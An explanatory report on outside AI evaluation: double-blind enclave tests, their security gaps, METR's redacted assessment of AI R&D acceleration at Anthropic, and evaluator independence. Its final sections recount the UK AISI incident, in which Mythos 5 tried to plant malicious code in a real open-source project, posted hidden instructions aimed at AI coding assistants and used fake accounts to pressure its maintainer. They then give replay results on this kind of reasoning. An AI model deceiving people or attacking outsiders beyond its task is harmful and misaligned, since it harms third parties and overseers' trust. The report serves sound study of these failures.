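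- AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and judged them.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

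Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The paper, Google's announcement and OpenMined's post all describe the pilot without giving a safety score. The paper also omits the number of prompts. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure can run from start to finish, but not that Gemini is safe or unsafe. A score would have been useful because MLCommons could have compared it with Gemini's score on the official prompts to check whether those prompts had leaked.

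"Frontier-class" is also a generous description of the model. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview version from June 2025, so the model was over a year old when Google announced the pilot, and it had been a light version from the start. Google therefore risked less by uploading it than it would have with its best model. MLCommons's prompts were real secrets, and a leak would have used up part of its reserve of unseen prompts.

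### How far the guarantee depended on Google

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues write that this protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user, which in most uses neither has much reason to do. But in this pilot the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test. Google owned the model and the servers, built the enclave's operating system and ran the service that checked the attestation. OpenMined, which supplied the software for both sides, thanks Google for early funding and support. Half of the paper's 30 authors have a Google affiliation, but Trask and colleagues openly acknowledge three weaknesses.

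First, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The approved-list method works only if a developer writes its hidden code entirely with functions from open libraries. Gemini's software contains Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation, so some code that it could neither read nor restrict ran in the same enclave as the decrypted prompts. The fingerprint would show that nobody had swapped this code for another version, but not what the code did. Google's model server received its prompts over a channel that works only within one machine, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't by itself stop a program from opening a second connection.

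Second, outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated its build process. AVERI could confirm that it had the version Google had published, but it had to trust that this version came from the public code.

Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot therefore fell short of the design Trask and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper, in which each participant does its own verification without a central service.

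The paper doesn't discuss a fourth weakness. It says a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but in October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech had already published an attack, TEE.fail, that contradicts this. They put a small device between a memory chip and its socket, recorded the encrypted traffic and extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI software outside Nvidia's protection while appearing to be inside it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls the attack cheap and simple, although the attacker must also have taken control of the server's operating system.

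Most attackers can't get into a data centre to do this, but a cloud company can, because it owns the building. There is no sign that Google did anything like this, and it would have taken a deliberate effort by people with a lot to lose. Still, the pilot protects much better against accidental leaks than against a determined developer. The prompts never passed through the ordinary API and its logs, so they were very unlikely to end up in a training set by mistake, which is probably the more common danger.

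An obvious improvement would be to rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the result. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, offers something similar called a "verifiable clean room", where the auditor supplies the test and the lab the weights. A neutral host would remove most of Google's special position, but the code would still be uninspected.

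### What else an evaluator has to trust

Even with a neutral host, the prompts stay secret only if several other things hold:

- The chip makers must keep their signing keys safe. Their lowest-level software is also closed, so nobody else can rebuild it. This software is the same for every customer, which at least makes it hard to target one evaluator.
- The fingerprints must cover everything that matters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in another enclave system, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used the settings to load harmful code without changing it.
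- The people who approve the code must understand it. A hostile line in a long program is easy to miss.
- Everyone who handles the prompts outside the enclave must keep them private. For AILuminate this includes the suppliers who wrote them, under strict confidentiality agreements, and the AVERI staff who read the responses.

The WhatsApp example also casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation in the pilot paper that if a future advanced model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt. They explain that the computer takes the fingerprints as the software loads. A later change would go unnoticed unless something kept taking fingerprints.

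### Whether the tested model is the one people use

An enclave keeps the developer from seeing the test, but the developer still chooses which model to upload. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for evaluation and sell another. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

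The attestation identifies the software but not the weights, which arrive later as data. Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the uploaded weights matched the model behind Google's public API. The enclave could also calculate a fingerprint of the weights for the evaluator to publish. But customers could confirm that their own answers came from a model with the same fingerprint only if the developer also ran the model it serves them in enclaves.

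An easier check is to send a few hundred prompts that aren't secret, such as AILuminate's practice prompts, to both the enclave and the public API. If the model refused far more often in the enclave, the evaluator would know that something was different. The evaluator should compare refusal rates rather than exact wording, because responses vary by chance and the hardware may differ. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* states that the company trained this model on its own chips, while the pilot used an Nvidia chip.

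A difference could arise without cheating. A commercial chatbot often has a system prompt, as well as filters that block some requests before they reach the model. If the developer uploads only the model, the enclave test leaves out those safeguards and may make the product look more dangerous than it is.

### Whether the hidden items are any good

Secrecy does nothing for the quality of the items, and in a double-blind test even the developer can't look for mistakes. Rajore and colleagues suggest showing a random sample to an independent auditor. If a share *a* of the items is sound, then:

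chance that *k* random items are all sound ≈ *a*^*k*

With *a* = 0.95 and *k* = 100, the chance is 0.006. So if an auditor checks 100 items and finds no fault, it is very likely that at least 95% of the whole set is sound. The evaluator has to reveal those 100 items to the auditor.

A dishonest evaluator could show the auditor good items and then test the model on bad ones. To prevent this, the evaluator first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which hides the item and prevents the evaluator from changing it later. The auditor picks commitments at random and receives the keys to reveal those items. During the test, the enclave checks that the items it receives match the published commitments.

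The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a faulty item, which FrontierMath shows is harder than drawing one. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems. At that rate, a random sample of ten would contain a faulty problem more than 99% of the time. But reviewers who checked a random sample before the launch found errors in only about 1 problem in 20, so they must have missed errors in other problems they drew.

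### Searching private training data

An enclave keeps new prompts out of future training data, but it can't show whether older prompts are already in the data a model was trained on. Checking this requires searching the training data, which developers also keep private. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of such a search with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that acted as the developer.

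The evaluator wanted to know whether a hidden collection of over 200,000 documents contained information about three biological agents, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. It wrote a keyword search and tested it on mock data with the same structure as the real documents. EleutherAI read and approved the code, ran it on the real data and inspected the results, and the evaluator received only a summary.

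The search flagged about 60 documents. Because the organisers knew which documents were relevant, they could measure how well it had worked:

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

A search that misses two fifths of the relevant documents can't show that the training data is clean. Searching for leaked test items would be harder still, since copies on the web are often paraphrased or translated. A better search method would find more, and the aim here was to try out the procedure rather than to find everything.

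The arrangement also protects only the developer. The developer reads the evaluator's code, so a search for secret test items would reveal them. The evaluator must also trust that the developer ran the search on the complete, real data and reported the result honestly. OpenMined leaves that problem for future work. Running the search in an enclave would hide the items and prove which code had run, but the developer could still upload an incomplete copy of its data.

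### Cost and larger models

The encryption itself adds little time, under 5% according to Trask and colleagues, who take the figure from Nvidia rather than from the pilot. In the TRUCE timings, the slowdown was about 1% for Llama2-7B but reached 18% for BERT, a far smaller model that takes less than two milliseconds per item.

Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, but don't say how many hours of work these took or what the pilot cost. As a rough comparison, NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review another Google system, Private AI Compute, which runs AI models on users' private data. That review didn't include the confidential-computing platform underneath. Evaluators could share the cost of such a review if they all used the same software, but each new version of a developer's own code would need another review.

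The participants in the 2024 trial wanted something as simple as the lock icon that marks a secure website, so that users could rely on the result without studying the certificates. Trask and colleagues still described this as the long-term goal in 2026.

The other obstacle is model size. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would have to attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Even then, the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model's design, a risk that the organisers of the 2024 trial raised. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next.

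Both trials also used the simplest kind of test, in which the model receives a prompt and answers it. An agent works in many steps and needs tools and files, and all the software that supports it would have to run inside the enclave and pass review. This seems feasible for a coding test such as SWE-bench Pro V2, whose agents can connect only to the server that runs the model. It would be much harder for a test that needs the live web, because any outgoing connection could leak the prompts.

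## METR's assessment of Anthropic: an audit that needed company data

An enclave can hide an evaluator's prompts from a developer, but some claims about a company can't be settled by prompting its models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which its staff now use heavily for research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If models help build better models, progress may keep speeding up, which would leave outsiders less time to notice a dangerous model.

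Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading models, but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

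### What outside tests miss

Anyone can run Anthropic's public models on the same benchmarks and plot the scores against the release dates, but the company may have had each model for months before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes equally large improvements in months 0, 8 and 16, and releases them in months 6, 11 and 16 because it is getting quicker at releasing. Outsiders see a new model every five months and think progress is 1.6 times as fast as it is. If the company keeps its best models to itself, outsiders will instead think progress is slower than it is.

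Even a correct graph doesn't show why progress is as fast as it is. A developer can speed up by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or giving them better AI tools, and all three raise the same scores. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure how far AI has automated AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

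### What METR saw

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of evidence, which also includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

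METR didn't test any unreleased model itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to do so. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. The project looks most like the second of four audit levels on Brundage and colleagues' scale, except that an auditor at that level would also repeat some of the company's tests.

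One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline and avoid the mistake in the example above.

For the scores, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single number. It compared how fast the scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before:

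| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The second row is the bigger problem because a capability index has no natural unit. Whether a rise from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 150 to 160 depends on assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling. METR must have relied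 on its other evidence to settle on "about twice".

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Access to internal scores changed the estimate only a little. Mowshowitz compares the 1.9 with the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had already published alongside one of its Haiku models. The internal scores helped more in explaining the estimate. From public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, though Anthropic's fairly slow progress before late 2025 may exaggerate the contrast.

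### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

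In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the figure is consistent with only a doubling of progress, though the two seem hard to reconcile.

The argument starts from the idea that a model's capability is the product of the training methods and the training compute, so their growth rates add up. If methods improve at rate *g* and compute grows at rate *h*, then doubling the total without speeding up compute requires methods to improve at:

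2(*g* + *h*) − *h* = 2*g* + *h*

That is 2 + *h*/*g* times the old rate. Cotra estimates it at about 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to compute contributing between half as much as methods and the same amount. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, each enters as a square root, so researchers must do about 6 to 9 times as much work (the square of 2.5 to 3). Cotra also allows for a somewhat lower factor, but settles on roughly 10 because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

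The match with the polls depends on the exponent on work, which nobody knows. A threefold rise in the rate of discovery requires 9 times the work if the exponent is 0.5, about 5 times if it is 0.7, and about 39 times if it is 0.3. The calculation therefore shows only that a figure like 12 isn't absurd.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR writes that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors speed up.

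This reason is believable, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would help anyone who wanted to copy it. But the same details would help outsiders dispute METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of the conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

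Readers can dispute the published benchmark results, but they have much less information for judging the two conclusions that matter most for what happens next. METR credited AI with most of the speed-up, but Cotra notes that its reasons are missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too.

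METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what was left out. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. A second auditor with the same access might well have reached a different figure. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let officials read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

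AP (2026) left out some of the finding's limits when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, which have clear answers that are easy to grade. The evidence is much thinner for choosing what to research next, which is not a well-specified task.

### What the public version of the risk report left out

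METR also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

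The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty about the number that the safety policy depends on. Finding this omission required someone with access to both documents, since no test of Claude could have revealed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company had crossed it by October.

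The estimates don't show whether the threshold of 2 has been reached, because they range from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on whether the threshold applies to the total increase in pace or only to AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the total meets the threshold, but AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old one. According to Cotra's summary, the policy refers to the total.

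METR had also found faults in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests of the model, among other evidence, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. Outside tests can be enough when a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous in a particular way, but they are much less useful for judging how much a capable model has already changed the company that built it.

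### Which claims need which access

The claims an auditor may have to judge can be sorted by the access they require:

| Access needed | Example of a claim | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | The chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests | Anyone can repeat the test with new items |
| An unreleased model | The next model can't help an amateur to build a weapon | Outsiders can repeat the test only if the company later releases the same version |
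| Internal records | Progress has doubled, and extra computing power isn't the cause | Readers can redo the calculation from any published figures, but can't confirm the figures |
| Staff | AI is the main reason for the speed-up | Readers see the auditor's summary of the interviews |

Encrypted hardware can help with the first two rows, because the auditor needs only the model's answers. For the other two, a person has to read the company's records or talk to its employees. The auditor also depends on the company to hand over all the relevant records, and omissions are hard to notice from outside.

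An audit report can easily mix claims from different rows. METR's statement that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast belongs in the third row, while the 80% figure is a judgement that draws on the third and fourth. Even a reader who trusts METR completely should have less confidence in the 80% figure.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Readers who can't check the evidence themselves have to consider who checked it. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 2025. Evaluators who use AEF-1 fill in a checklist about the conditions they worked under. The standard requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor owns in the evaluator, and state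 whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR states on its website that donations fund its work. This arrangement poses less of a conflict of interest than FrontierMath's, where OpenAI paid for the test and owned the questions.

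The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has many flaws. People involved in the forum had answered an earlier post of his by pointing him to the standard. He read it and responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

The checklist asks only whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month or hopes to join next month can truthfully answer "no". The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's most striking example is from METR's assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. He cites METR's own list of disclosures, so METR revealed more than the checklist asked for, and the fault lies with the standard. Disclosing the conflict didn't remove it, though, as taking the person off the project would have.

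Bak-Coleman's second METR example is less favourable. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's job at OpenAI in the report's checklist, although Cunningham had written about the move on his own website.

AEF-1 forbids a company under test from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't forbid the company's rivals from doing so. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its evaluators, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. The American Heart Association, by comparison, lets an expert with a tie to a competing company join a discussion but not vote on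 the recommendations that the tie affects.

An evaluator funded by donations may depend on people who own part of an AI company. Refusing a developer's money does little for the evaluator's independence if its donors gain or lose money with that developer. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets these stakes stay undisclosed, and the objection applies to METR as much as to any other evaluator.

METR needs Anthropic's permission for its next assessment, and no disclosure form can change that. The record so far is mildly reassuring, because METR criticised the February report and then got far more access in August, but it covers only one relationship over a few months.

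The headline result from November is also a poor test of METR's independence, because it may have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about the same acceleration since September. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence that it will publish findings the company dislikes.

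Personal ties are harder to cover with a checklist. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. That may be right, but few people understand how companies train leading models, and many of them have worked at those companies or know people who do. Requiring evaluators to recuse themselves from evaluating a prospective employer, or one they worked for in the past few years, would fix the worst of the problem without shutting these people out of the field.

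### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Within days, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter with conditions for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

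- Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.
- Variety. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Transparency. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
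- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering result.
- Access. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and talk to employees in private.

The letter names AEF-1 as one example of how to write down such terms, but says far more work is needed. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and people who run evaluation organisations and stand to get more work if companies agree.

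METR's assessment met some of these conditions. METR took no payment and reported that its team disagreed. The assessment fell short on redaction, since Anthropic could remove anything non-public. But under the letter's narrower rule, Anthropic might still have removed nearly as much, because a company can describe almost any detail of its research methods as intellectual property. An outside arbiter who rules on each redaction would probably help readers more than a shorter list of permitted reasons.

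On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The letter's stricter rule, against other significant business with that company, may be hard for a large consulting firm to meet.

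An earlier METR review had stricter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The comparison with banks leaves out that the law prevents a bank from dismissing its supervisor. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that claims about AI safety still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address how evaluators are funded and chosen, but a company could still refuse to open its records unless a law required it to.

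The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company could point to its embedded evaluators whenever someone asked to see the evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to talk of auditing. An accountant checks standard claims by settled methods, but no such methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts have to use their judgement, other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR once took a similar line in a forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. Its work on the August report does count as an audit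 in the ordinary sense, because METR took a specific claim and looked for evidence that it was true. But the redactions prevented the open argument that Cotra wants.

### How Anthropic has responded

Anthropic has usually responded to METR's reviews by changing its documents. After the criticism of the February report, METR expected a revised version and published a second review to cover the changes. METR (2026) also reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and the company supplied a revised version on 3 March.

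According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its share sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, a stronger statement than the one in the public August report. METR's assessment came out the same week, but it is unclear whether METR's work influenced the wording.

Changes in how the companies train their models are harder to trace to an outside review. By late September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Cotra connects those decisions to a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

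## The UK AI Security Institute's replayed incident: test tasks and real conduct

One of that summer's incidents took place in late July 2026, during an outside evaluator's test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well several leading models could hack. Each model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as it usually did at the time. Claude Mythos 5 also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

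UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical report, which Willison quotes. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

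In the most serious run, Mythos 5 picked an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. It posted hidden instructions meant to mislead AI coding assistants and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes to the project. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

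The institute's mistakes contributed to the incident. Cyber Daily reports that staff had set up the challenge incorrectly, so it had no apparent solution. They also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear to staff that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) needed that instruction. These mistakes explain why Mythos 5 looked for another way in, but not why it chose one that involved deceiving a stranger.

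The incident gives test designers a rare measurement of actual conduct, because the internet and the people on it were real. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 35%.

Anthropic's own tests had given only a partial warning. In its published assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and better than that of most earlier Claude models, but added that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

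### Replaying the attack

To find out why this happened, the institute ran the episode again in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made use of a routine step in long tasks. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. By editing the summary, the researchers could change what the model knew and leave everything else the same:

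1. They took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They corrected its misleading wording. For example, the model had referred to real people as "personas".
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. One explained that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and another that an attack would affect real people.
4. In some runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the result of every command, so nothing reached the internet.
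5. In others, they asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, whether an attack would harm a real person, and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran the continuation 25 times with each. This gave 225 runs per model and 2,250 for the ten models in this part of the study. The models continued the attack in 42% of these runs, including those in which a model only prepared a harmful action.

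With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which would be unlikely if its true rate of continuing were below 89%. An auditor who had only asked the questions would have concluded that the model understood the situation and would stop.

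Adding a direct order worked much better than giving the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, although developers would normally put such an order in the instructions at the start of a task, where a model may give it more weight than in a summary.

Asking a model about harm makes it think about harm, which helps explain the gap between its answers and its conduct. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and in many of the others the model may never have considered it. That doesn't make the question a better test of conduct, because nobody interrupts a working agent to ask whether its next step would hurt someone.

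Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they answered that an attack would do harm. The other five were Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their conduct depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

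### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave poor reasons. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of notes for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must have a solution and this was the only route it had found. Sometimes it took a clock showing 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, though that was the correct year.

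Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model arguing the opposite had few good arguments to choose from. Mythos 5 also answered "simulated" more often the longer it had been working on the attack, which is better evidence. New information probably did not cause this increase. Claude Opus 5 judged what the model had seen along the way in 25 of these runs, and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, no evidence in six and evidence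 for a link in one. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation in terms of training is still a guess, because they had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### One hundred new scenarios

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is. The institute therefore generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target that the model was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

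| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
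| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they stopped. If it does, the two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties and might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it wrote so much that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs.

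Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable overall, but in this test Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. An average over many kinds of behaviour can hide a large difference in one of them.

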